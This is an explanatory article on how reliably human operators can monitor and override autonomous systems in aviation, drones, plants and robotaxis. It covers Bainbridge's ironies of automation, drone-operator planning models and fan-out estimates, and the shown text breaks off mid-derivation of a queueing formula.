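# How reliably people can override autonomous systems in transport, military and industrial settings

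## What it takes for a person to intervene

Human override gives a person the means to correct or stop a machine that otherwise runs itself. Pilots can override the autopilot, drivers can override lane-keeping systems, missile crews can override automated air defences, and control-room staff can override the automation in refineries and power stations. Designers and regulators often count that person as a safeguard, expecting someone to notice and step in if the automation fails. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, call this using the human as a safety function. They accept that it can work, but anyone who relies on it has to show that the person will perform the function reliably, a step they think discussions of autonomous systems often skip.

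In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine handles the moment-to-moment control while a person, the operator, sets goals, watches and sometimes steps in. The name comes from an analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and leaves the details to them. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, distinguishes a strict sense from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer runs its own control loop, reading sensors, acting on the world and correcting itself, while the operator sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. In the broad sense, the computer may only condense data for display or turn the operator's commands into detailed movements. The strict sense matters more for override, because a machine that runs its own control loop can go wrong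 while the operator is looking elsewhere.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the operator's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan's *Automation* adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. An intervention is any action the operator takes to change what the machine is doing. If it replaces or cancels the machine's command, it is an override, and if the operator then takes manual control, it is a takeover. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.

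### Approval, veto and takeover on request

Sheridan and Verplank set out the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At one level the computer acts only if the operator approves, and at the next it acts unless the operator objects in time. Critics object that the scale has only one dimension. According to an essay at STS Roundtable, it covers only cases in which more automation means less human control, and Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. For judging an override, it helps to ask the narrower question of what happens if the operator does nothing.

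Under prior approval, the system proposes each action and carries it out only after an operator confirms it. If the operator is absent or slow, the only result is a delay, provided that waiting is safe. The danger is that the operator will confirm actions without checking them.

When a person has only a veto, the machine acts unless that person stops it, so any lapse of attention lets the machine's choice stand. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that select and engage targets with no further input but that a supervising operator can override.

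In takeover on request, the machine runs alone until it reaches a limit it can detect, then signals the operator to assume control. If nobody responds, nobody is in control unless the designers have added an automatic fallback, a safe action that the machine takes by itself. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive behind the Pentagon definition, similarly requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and area to either terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. A machine can request help only with problems it detects. For other faults, the operator must still watch the machine and veto its actions when necessary.

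### The steps of an intervention and the time they take

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing. An operator who steps in has to go through the same stages by detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. The action then has to take effect while it can still help.

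Faults are hard to detect, partly because a working controller hides them. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control compensates for a developing fault, so the trend may become visible only once it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Engineers often count gradual decline as a strength in people, but it makes a machine harder to monitor.

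How well an operator understands an autonomous system depends on what the interface provides. People who steer by hand know which command they have just issued, whereas a supervisor usually sees only the result. In *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024), ten participants watched a cursor chase one of three moving targets and pressed a key to show which one it was following. They were right 88.3% of the time, with an average lag of 0.49 seconds, when they rested a hand on a joystick that moved with the controller's own. When they could only see the joystick move, they were right 84.7% of the time with a lag of 0.56 seconds, and without any view of the command they were right 86.6% of the time with a lag of 0.61 seconds. The experiment was small, a human experimenter stood in for the machine and tracked less well in some conditions than in others, and only the difference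 in accuracy between touch and sight was statistically significant. The results suggest that displays affect how well a supervisor recognises a machine's goal, and that an extra visual signal can distract as easily as help.

Operators can choose and carry out only the commands that the interface, the rules or the machine's design allows. A lift attendant, for example, can hold the door but cannot repair the motor.

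If an operator gets each of the four steps right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all four succeed only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The steps are probably not independent, though, because a tired or distracted operator is likely to do worse at every step. For example, an operator might be alert on nine occasions out of ten, with 99% success at each step, and drowsy on the tenth, with 59%. The average for each step is still 95%, and overall success rises to 88%, but it is only 12% when the operator is drowsy. These averages don't show that the safeguard is nearly useless under some conditions. The same problem affects any human error probability, which is the estimated chance that an operator fails at a defined task under stated conditions.

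An operator can also do everything right and be late. The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which an intervention can still work. Call it $B$. The intervention fails when

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}} > B$$

These times vary between people and between occasions, so a designer has to treat the operator's behaviour as a stochastic response, one that only probabilities can describe. Take an invented case in which the total time required follows a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of the time then follows the ordinary bell curve, and the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses. Let the median be 3 seconds and the budget 7 seconds. The chance of being late is

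$$P(\text{late}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(7/3)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. With $\sigma$ at 0.6, about 8% of responses are late. With $\sigma$ at 1.0, about 20% are.

Half of the responses take less than 3 seconds in both hypothetical cases, so the median alone would not distinguish them. But to bring late responses down to 1%, the designer would have to allow about 12 seconds in the first case and about 31 seconds in the second. The operator's response must also be correct. If accuracy and timeliness are independent, an operator who is right 81% of the time and on time 92% of the time succeeds on 75% of occasions. The wider spread of response times in the second case lowers that to 65%.

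Bainbridge argued that where a failure can develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised water reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. In her view, if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Manual shutdown is workable where the plant can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Between these cases, operators may be able to gain time with heavily drilled responses, which require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself, but an aircraft in flight cannot do this because someone or something has to stabilise it.

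### How supervision changes the operator

All of these calculations assume that the operator's properties are fixed. Parasuraman and colleagues warn against this assumption because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Researchers have described four such changes, each affecting a different part of an intervention.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth, whose 1950 report Bainbridge cites, ran the founding experiments. In his best-known task, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate dropped after about the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible and that alarms have to do it, which overstates the evidence, since Mackworth's watchers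 still caught signals at a lower rate. Her question of who notices when the alarm stops working is harder to answer. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Sheridan and Hennessy mention an earlier study, by Wood in 1982, in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to an algorithm despite ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. People do not always defer.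 Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves and then checked the computer, and the added workload made their performance worse than it was without the aid. Both results fit Sheridan and Hennessy's explanation that operators act on how trustworthy they perceive a system to be, which they can overestimate or underestimate.

An operator may also lose situation awareness, the working knowledge of what the system is doing and is about to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and the researchers attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the shift from active to passive processing of information.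 Bainbridge had earlier observed that operators who ran process plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

Manual skill also fades, though the original evidence for this is less direct because it compares experts with novices. Bainbridge relies on studies that Edwards and Lees collected in 1974, in which experienced process operators moved a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge added the general observation that physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, and inferred that a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a novice. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd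 reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* ties these effects into one argument about design. Designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that they cannot automate, usually because nobody can specify those tasks in advance. These are an arbitrary collection of the hardest and rarest jobs, above all monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. The machine does the easy routine work that would have kept operators practised and informed. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than average, even though they have become less skilled.

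Monitoring is also difficult. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the task was automated because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either.

Bainbridge thought that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills their supervisors had gained as manual operators, which later supervisors would lack. Her remedies were costly. She proposed regular periods of hands-on control, simulators, and training in general strategies for unforeseen faults, which can't be simulated. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

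Later writers have largely agreed. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2018) argues that the ironies arise because removing operators from a system does not remove human error from it. Alexander and colleagues expect supervisors of unmanned aircraft to face the "control-room problem" they describe in nuclear and chemical plants, where operators struggle to stay vigilant through quiet periods and then have to act without the understanding or practice they need.

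### The case for keeping the operator

None of this shows that a system would be safer without the person. Sheridan and Hennessy reported the prevailing belief that human supervisors of complex processes were far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances. Computers have improved a great deal since that judgement was made in 1984, but the reason Sheridan and Hennessy gave for it is less dated. The designers of an optimal controller must specify what counts as a good outcome and how the system behaves, and they are least able to do so for situations they have not foreseen.

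Alexander and colleagues make a related point about rules. Following a real procedure takes interpretation and judgement, though safety engineers like to picture operators as simply following procedures with some variation. Some researchers go further and hold that complex systems stay safe only because people improvise beyond any procedure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to variability in human performance, arguing that the field regards it as a liability but depends on it for most of its own solutions to work. The spread in the timing example above would then be partly useful, because the freedom that makes responses hard to predict also lets people respond to events no one planned for. This is a serious argument, but that freedom does not make the slowest responses any faster when people have only seven seconds to act. Bainbridge would have accepted much of the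 argument, since she called people impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure, but less effective under it.

The Apollo 11 landing in July 1969 is a well-documented rescue of this kind. NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Report* (1969) describes how the lunar module's automatic guidance was bringing the craft down among boulders near a large crater. The computer could not detect the boulders, but Neil Armstrong saw them through the window. He took control of the craft's attitude, flew past the crater and landed on smoother ground with less than a minute of fuel to spare. The takeover was only partial, because the computer kept adjusting the engine to hold the rate of descent he selected. Armstrong had practised manual landings intensively, was already looking at the ground and had a couple of minutes to act. A plant operator who is several hours into a quiet shift and last ran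 the process by hand a year ago is much less prepared to take over.

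## A surveillance drone whose operator has limited choices and uncertain responses

Engineers can describe an operator's limits and lapses in the same mathematical model as the machine, then calculate how well the two will perform together. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) did this for a surveillance drone in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*. They wanted software that plans a drone's route around what the operator is likely to do. In one accident they mention, the operator of a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, commanded it to taxi at 6 knots, but under its mission-planning software it accelerated to 155 knots, ran off the runway and crashed. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016) used the same surveillance scenario in a journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*.

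### The road map and the operator's commands

The drone must photograph targets at six waypoints, w1 to w6. The roads between them pass through nine road points, r1 to r9, and each waypoint has eight angle points around it, 45 degrees apart, from which the drone can approach or leave. That makes 63 positions. Parts of the map are restricted operating zones, where flying may be dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

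At the time, a mission like this needed at least two people, one to fly the drone and one to steer the camera and interpret the images. In the model, the drone does most of the flying and a single operator works the camera. If an image is poor, the operator can ask for another loiter, which is a circuit of the waypoint. At the checkpoints w2, w5 and w6, the operator can also pick the next road and, in a second version of the model, the angle. The operator's actions are restricted to these commands, and none of them turns the drone round halfway along a road or abandons the mission.

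Camera work is a stochastic response in this model, so each attempt has some probability of producing a good image. The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In many of the calculations, accuracy is 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and a more proficient operator has higher accuracy at both levels. Fatigue sets in after a fixed number of images and multiplies accuracy by a discount factor. A factor of 0.7, for example, lowers 0.9 to 0.63 and 0.8 to 0.56.

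Feng and colleagues did not test real operators or have data on them. They call their numbers fictional, but chose them to match general trends in research on human performance. One study they cite found that response rates in a watching task fell after as little as 3 minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of the initial rate, which is close to a discount factor of 0.7. The mission times and risks that follow show how the model behaves and do not predict how a real drone crew would perform.

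### Planning around an operator whose habits are known

A Markov decision process describes a system that moves step by step between situations, or states. In each state a decision-maker picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that affects what happens next, such as how many images a tiring operator has already taken.

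A strategy is a rule for picking an action in every state. To find the best one, the software works out the lowest expected cost of finishing the mission from each state $s$, written $V(s)$:

$$V(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. The best action minimizes the sum of immediate cost and expected later cost.

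If the operator's choices were also left open, the software would plan as though it controlled them. Feng and colleagues therefore gave each choice a fixed probability, such as the chance that the operator picks r2, r3 or r8 at w6. In principle, training logs could supply these probabilities. The combined model of drone and operator had about 60,000 states, which the program PRISM could easily handle.

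The first mission was to cover all six waypoints as quickly as possible. It took longer when the operator was less accurate, tired sooner, or lost more accuracy to fatigue or high workload.

These errors are fairly cheap, because a bad image costs only one more loiter, or 10 time units. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected delay at a waypoint is

$$D = \frac{10(1-p)}{p}$$

An operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 has an average $p$ of 0.85 and an expected delay of about 1.8 time units. A fatigue discount of 0.7 raises the delay to about 7 units. The least accurate operator that Feng and colleagues modelled had accuracies of 0.2 and 0.1 and an expected delay of about 57 units, even without the fatigue discount.

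Flying one stretch of road between neighbouring points takes 60 units, longer than that very poor operator's average delay. The short route from w6 to w2, through r8 and r7, takes three stretches, or 180 units, but crosses a restricted zone. The long route, through r2, r1, w1 and r9, takes five stretches, or 300 units. An operator who sends the drone the long way adds 120 units, equal to 12 extra loiters.

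The same pattern appeared when the software balanced mission time against visits to restricted zones. Feng and colleagues drew Pareto curves, which show where neither goal can improve without worsening the other. For a shorter mission covering w1, w2 and w6, the fastest plan took about 400 time units, with an expected 0.75 visits to restricted zones. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 units. Changing the operator's route choices moved the curve most, followed by changing accuracy, while changing the fatigue settings moved it only a little. When the operator was more likely to pick a road through a zone, the expected number of visits rose, and so did the time needed to avoid them.

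If an operator has consistent habits, the planning software can take them into account when choosing the order in which the drone visits waypoints. Feng and colleagues imagined a cautious operator who always avoids the zones by choosing r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The software sends the drone to w6 first, lets the operator direct it back towards w1, and reaches w2 last, where the choice of r5 no longer matters. This route uses 8 units of fuel. A second imagined operator chooses r7 at w2, so the drone goes to w2 first and continues through the zone to w6, using 5 units.

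### Planning for the worst choices

Operators may depart from their habits, and one reason to have an operator is to redirect the drone when something unexpected happens. For such cases, Feng and colleagues used a stochastic two-player game, which is like a Markov decision process with the choices split between the drone and the operator. The drone still minimises the expected cost in its own states. In the operator's states, the calculation assumes the operator makes the available choice with the highest expected cost. Feng and colleagues use this worst case when they cannot, or do not want to, restrict what the operator may do, and it does not mean they think operators are hostile.

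An unrestricted worst case can be absurd. On a mission to cover all six waypoints, the operator could send the drone round w2, w6 and w5 for ever. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues added a delegation probability $d$, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. The expected cost at a checkpoint is then

$$V = d \cdot V_{\text{best road}} + (1-d) \cdot V_{\text{worst road}}$$

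More delegation shortened the worst-case mission. For the three-waypoint mission, expected times were about 300 to 500 units when the delegation probability was between 0.4 and 1. When the operator delegated nothing, the worst case was around 3,500 units. Feng and colleagues do not list all the settings behind the 3,500 figure, so it can only be compared roughly with the 400 units for an operator with known habits.

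The delay can grow so fast because the drone may have to repeat the same detour many times. Suppose the drone needs to leave w6 by r8, but the operator always picks r3 unless the choice is delegated to the drone. Each time the operator picks r3, the drone flies there, turns back and tries again, which adds 120 units to the delay. If the probability of delegation is $d$, the expected delay is $120(1-d)/d$, which is about 13 units when $d$ is 0.9, 120 when it is 0.5 and 1,080 when it is 0.1.

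The benefit of delegation follows from the assumptions. The planner knows every cost exactly, while the worst-case operator tries to make the total as high as possible, so moving a choice from the operator to the planner can never raise that total. The calculation gives no value to redirecting the drone to an unforeseen emergency, although this was one of the reasons for leaving the operator's choices open. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much real operators should delegate.

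Feng and colleagues suggest using a range of plausible habits, which is a compromise between assuming fixed habits and assuming the worst case. If logs showed that operators at one junction chose the bridge between 40% and 70% of the time, the software could plan for the worst probability in that range. This gives more protection than assuming a single probability, without allowing for every conceivable choice. The plan is reliable only while the operator's behaviour stays within the range.

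Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2021) propose a different restriction in *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards*, which includes a drone case study. They assume that the opponent plays fairly, meaning that if a situation recurs for ever, the opponent keeps returning to every option available in it. A fair opponent cannot block progress for ever, but it could do so for a very long time, so fairness alone does not keep an intervention within a time budget.

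Feng and colleagues' model also leaves out several ways supervision fails. Their operator always recognises a bad image and asks for another, so a mistake adds time but never causes a missed target. They leave response times to future work. The model also assumes that operators are at least as accurate under low workload as under high. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites evidence that low workload can also degrade performance, which matters for an operator on a long, quiet watch.

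### Events that an operator cannot prevent

Limits on an operator's actions can make a goal impossible, however skilled the operator is. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of this problem in the 1980s, notably in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). In their theory, a supervisor is usually a control program, and the machine it controls is called the plant. The plant generates events by itself. The supervisor monitors these events and can disable only the controllable ones, and it cannot force any event to happen.

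Let $L$ be the set of all event sequences that the plant can produce, and $K$ the set that the designer permits. Write $\overline{K}$ for all the beginnings of permitted sequences, including the complete sequences, and $\Sigma_u$ for the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the plant to exactly the permitted behaviour only if

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

This is the controllability condition. It requires that if the plant has behaved permissibly so far, any uncontrollable event that can happen next is also permissible.

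Suppose a machine has two events, *start* and *overheat*, and can overheat only after it has started. The supervisor can disable *start* but not *overheat*. If the designer permits the machine to start but never to overheat, the condition fails because *overheat* can follow a permitted *start*. The supervisor can prevent overheating only by disabling *start*, which means the machine never runs.

To make the machine safe to run, the designer has to change either the machine or the rule. A cooling system might make overheating impossible, or a reliable cut-out might stop the motor before it overheats. A stop command helps only if it always takes effect before the machine overheats.

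The drone operator faces a similar limit at w2. Road point r7 lies outside the restricted zone, but r8, the next point on the way to w6, lies inside it. Once the operator has chosen r7, the drone's software controls whether it continues or turns back, and the operator cannot block the move to r8. To guarantee that the drone stays out of the zone, the operator must therefore refuse r7 at the checkpoint.

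Ramadge and Wonham's original theory does not account for how likely events are. If a machine overheats once in a million starts, a strict rule against overheating forbids starting it, whereas a Markov decision process lets the designer weigh that small risk against the benefit of running the machine. The strict rule suits hazards that are unacceptable at any probability. For most operations some risk is acceptable, and the designer then needs probabilities like those Feng and colleagues had to invent.

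### When fewer options help

An ideal operator, who always chooses the best available option, cannot do better with fewer options, because the smaller set contains nothing new. Real operators make mistakes, though, and the number of options can affect how often they make them, so removing some options may improve their choices.

Suppose an automated vehicle is heading for an obstacle and the operator has three options, with invented penalties of 100 for continuing, 40 for stopping and 10 for rerouting. The ideal operator reroutes. If the designer removes that option, the operator stops, and the penalty rises from 10 to 40.

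Now suppose an operator wrongly continues half the time when all three options are available and otherwise reroutes. The expected loss is $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 10 = 55$. With only two options, this operator continues a tenth of the time and otherwise stops, so the expected loss is $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 40 = 46$. Removing the best option reduces the expected loss because the operator makes the worst choice much less often.

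The improvement depends on a large fall in errors. If $e_3$ is the chance of wrongly continuing with three options and $e_2$ the chance with two, removing the reroute option helps only when

$$e_3 > \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}e_2$$

With $e_2$ at 0.1, the restriction would lower the expected cost only if the operator erred more than 40% of the time with three options. If the restriction left the error rate at one half, the expected cost would rise from 55 to 70.

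Operators may make fewer errors when they have fewer options. Wang and Pinto describe the Hick–Hyman law, under which decisions take longer when people have more options. If the drone keeps moving until the operator decides, a late decision has the same effect as choosing to continue. A complicated menu could therefore cause failures even if the operator would eventually have picked the right item.

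In the same example, an automatic stop would have a cost of 40, which is lower than the cost with either version of the error-prone operator. The operator is worth having only for hazards that the machine cannot recognise or should not respond to by stopping. Those are also the hazards for which a designer will find it hardest to choose in advance which options to remove.

Experiments on restricted choice support part of this argument. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested it with 1,600 people playing a wildfire game. An AI system scored the possible actions, and the game hid the ones that scored too far below the best. The researchers varied how strict this filter was to find the setting at which people did best. Players using the filter did about 30% better than people playing alone, and over 2% better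 than the AI system alone.

Most of the 30% gain probably came from the AI system's skill, since it played much better than unaided people. Still, the extra 2% suggests people can contribute when they choose from a good shortlist. The players could not choose an action outside the shortlist, so the experiment did not test whether people can override a system that has gone wrong.

*Give Me a Choice (2024)* found less evidence that a shorter list of actions helps in itself. Participants made better decisions when AI support let them select only one action than when it let them select two, four or six, but accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six. With one action, they also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than with two or six. A person who can select only one action is carrying out the system's decision, so this gain in accuracy is weak evidence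 about human judgement.

### Warning the operator early enough

Well-chosen options don't help an operator who learns of the problem too late. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, using a car that drives itself but sometimes needs its driver. They set four requirements for the controller. It must decide when to call the driver using only what has already happened. It should call only when necessary. It must warn the driver at least $T$ time steps before a possible failure, where $T$ is the driver's response time. It must keep driving correctly until the driver takes over, including during the $T-1$ steps after the warning.

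The designer first writes the driving rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the cars never collide". If a controller can obey the rules whatever other traffic does, the software builds that controller and the car needs no human help. Otherwise, the software finds the moves by which other traffic could force a violation and represents them as a graph of paths to failure.

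The software then removes every state fewer than $T$ steps from a failure, because a warning there would come too late. Among the remaining moves, it searches for the set with the lowest total weight that cuts every path to failure. The weights reflect how likely the failure is and how long the driver would have to be in control. The car warns the driver when it detects one of these moves.

In the example, car A has to follow car B and keep it in sight. Car C can move between them, blocking A's view and path. With $T$ set to one step, the software found three combinations of moves by the other cars, all from the same starting position, that should trigger a warning.

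The guarantee depends on the value of $T$, which the designer has to supply. Li and colleagues mention driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds but tested no drivers, and taking over can involve more than reacting to a signal. In the earlier timing example, with one-second steps, keeping late responses to 1% would require a $T$ of about 12, or 31 where response times vary more. Their proof covers the timing of the warning and the car's behaviour before the takeover, but not what the driver does afterwards.

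With a larger $T$, the car has to warn the driver earlier, when the traffic situation may still resolve harmlessly, so more of the warnings will be unnecessary. If a failure is possible within $T$ steps of the start of the journey, no warning can be early enough. Li and colleagues assume that this does not happen. A designer who cannot assume this needs an automatic fallback or has to forbid the journey, much as the supervisor refuses the *start* command.

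The driver may also miss the warning. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) includes attention in its model of shared control. In its example, which also uses assumed probabilities, a robot arm picks up a large object successfully 50% of the time by itself and 75% under human control. The operator can take over only when paying attention, and a request for attention works with probability 0.75. If there is time for only one request before the pick, overall success is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5$, or about 69%. That is better than the arm alone but lower than the 75% a designer would expect after testing only attentive operators.

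### Models built from real people's behaviour

Researchers have found it hard to replace such assumptions with measurements. Wang and Pinto point out that engineers can model a machine because they designed it, but have to develop a model of its operator from scratch. Many important variables, such as workload, trust and boredom, are hard to define precisely and impossible to observe directly. A mathematical proof does not remove this uncertainty because, as Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, its guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system.

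Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) came closer to real behaviour in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*. Three people flew surveillance missions in a drone simulator, and five steered a simulated wheelchair past a moving obstacle. The researchers built a probabilistic model of each person using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their commands.

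The learned drone strategy broke the mission's rules with probability 0.496, so it succeeded about half the time. For one wheelchair user, the success rate was about 55%. Both fell short of the 70% success rate the researchers required. They calculated the smallest changes to the person's choices that would reach this target. In the drone case, no action's probability in any state had to change by more than 0.038. Small corrections at every step can apparently add up to a large gain in safety.

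That gain comes from calculations with the learned model, which assumes that people do not change their behaviour when they receive assistance. This is doubtful, because people who know that a machine will correct them may steer less carefully. Measuring behaviour accurately also takes a lot of data. The researchers estimate that keeping the error in the predicted success rate within 0.05, with 99% confidence, requires 1,060 commands from a person, which is more than rare emergencies will supply.

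*Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games (2019)* models a narrower part of the problem, which is checking the location of a drone under attack. It refers to experiments with human operators that supplied success probabilities for this task. Results from such experiments could replace some invented accuracy values, but they do not show whether the operator would then intervene in time.

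Chen and Parker (2021), with Feng among their co-authors, ran an online study with 100 people for *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*. Participants found that plans allowing several actions were more informative and satisfying than plans allowing only one. The study measured participants' opinions of the plans, and an operator who is happier with more options may still choose badly among them. None of these experiments tested Feng and colleagues' route plans with working drone operators, so nobody yet knows how closely their fictional operator resembles a real one.

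## Remote staff supervising many drones or robotaxis

The drone operator in Feng and colleagues' model looked after a single aircraft. Robotaxi companies already have each employee support many vehicles, and the US military has long planned the same for its drones. Sharing an operator adds a way to fail, because a vehicle may need help while the operator is busy with another, and the wait uses up the vehicle's time budget.

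### Estimating how many vehicles one person can handle

The usual estimate, which researchers first developed for ground robots, needs only two quantities. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a vehicle can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long the operator takes to bring it back up. The number of vehicles one person can supervise, called the fan-out, is then

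$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose each vehicle runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. One operator could attend to ten vehicles in each 10-minute cycle, a fan-out of 10, but only by working without a pause and only if the vehicles needed help one after another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, the operator could supervise at most seven vehicles.

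Their main objection to the formula is that it leaves out waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue behind others, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that time as part of the interaction. With the queueing and unnoticed waits added together as $WT$, the formula becomes

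$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

In the example, 2 minutes of waiting per cycle would cut the estimate from ten vehicles to four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Nine of the 12 were officer cadets or serving officers, and none had operated real drones. The drones followed planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13.

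Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of the schedule, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods ahead and advice on how to avoid them. With the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to find and send a solution after selecting a drone in trouble. Drones in a queue waited an average of 35 seconds. When an operator failed to notice that a drone needed help, the wait averaged 264 seconds, with a standard deviation of 240. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Adding waiting times to the formula lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on which display operators used.

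The 36% fall occurred with the automatic weapons release. A veto takes little of an operator's time, but these operators still had to replan routes, and they overlooked drones that needed new ones. The advice about busy periods backfired. Operators who received it became absorbed in fixing schedule conflicts, which sometimes created new ones, and neglected drones that needed immediate help.

With only three people per display, the differences between displays are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds do not apply to real missions. Each person supervised four drones, and the waits would presumably be different with two or eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit on capacity and do not claim that it predicts the exact number.

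A later experiment by Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, tested more directly how waits depend on workload. In it, 74 participants supervised a mixed group of simulated vehicles. The busier the operators were, the longer their lapses in attention kept vehicles waiting. A computer simulation that included this relation reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for other combinations of vehicles. A fixed value of $WT$ is therefore too optimistic for a larger fleet, because extra vehicles make the operator busier and so slower to reach each one.

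### Uneven requests and long queues

Both fan-out formulas use average times, but a queue also depends on how much the times vary. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, argue that averages are not enough to describe how vehicles behave. They treat the whole system as random, with probabilities for what a vehicle does with and without the operator's attention, which vehicle the operator chooses next, and how long that choice takes. They estimated these probabilities from people running a simulated search and rescue mission, and report that the model could predict the effect of changes to the interface or the vehicles.

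The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result from queueing theory, shows how much variation in handling time affects the average wait. It applies when requests arrive at random and independently, and one operator answers them in order. Let $\tau$ be the mean handling time, $c$ the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean, and $\rho$ the share of time the operator is busy.

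A new request finds the operator busy with probability $\rho$. Long jobs occupy more of the operator's day than short ones, so a request is more likely to arrive during a long job. For that reason the average time left on the current job is $\tau(1+c^2)/2$, which is more than half the mean job when times vary. The new request must also wait for those already in the queue, and their handling time adds $\rho W$ on average, where $W$ is the mean wait. So

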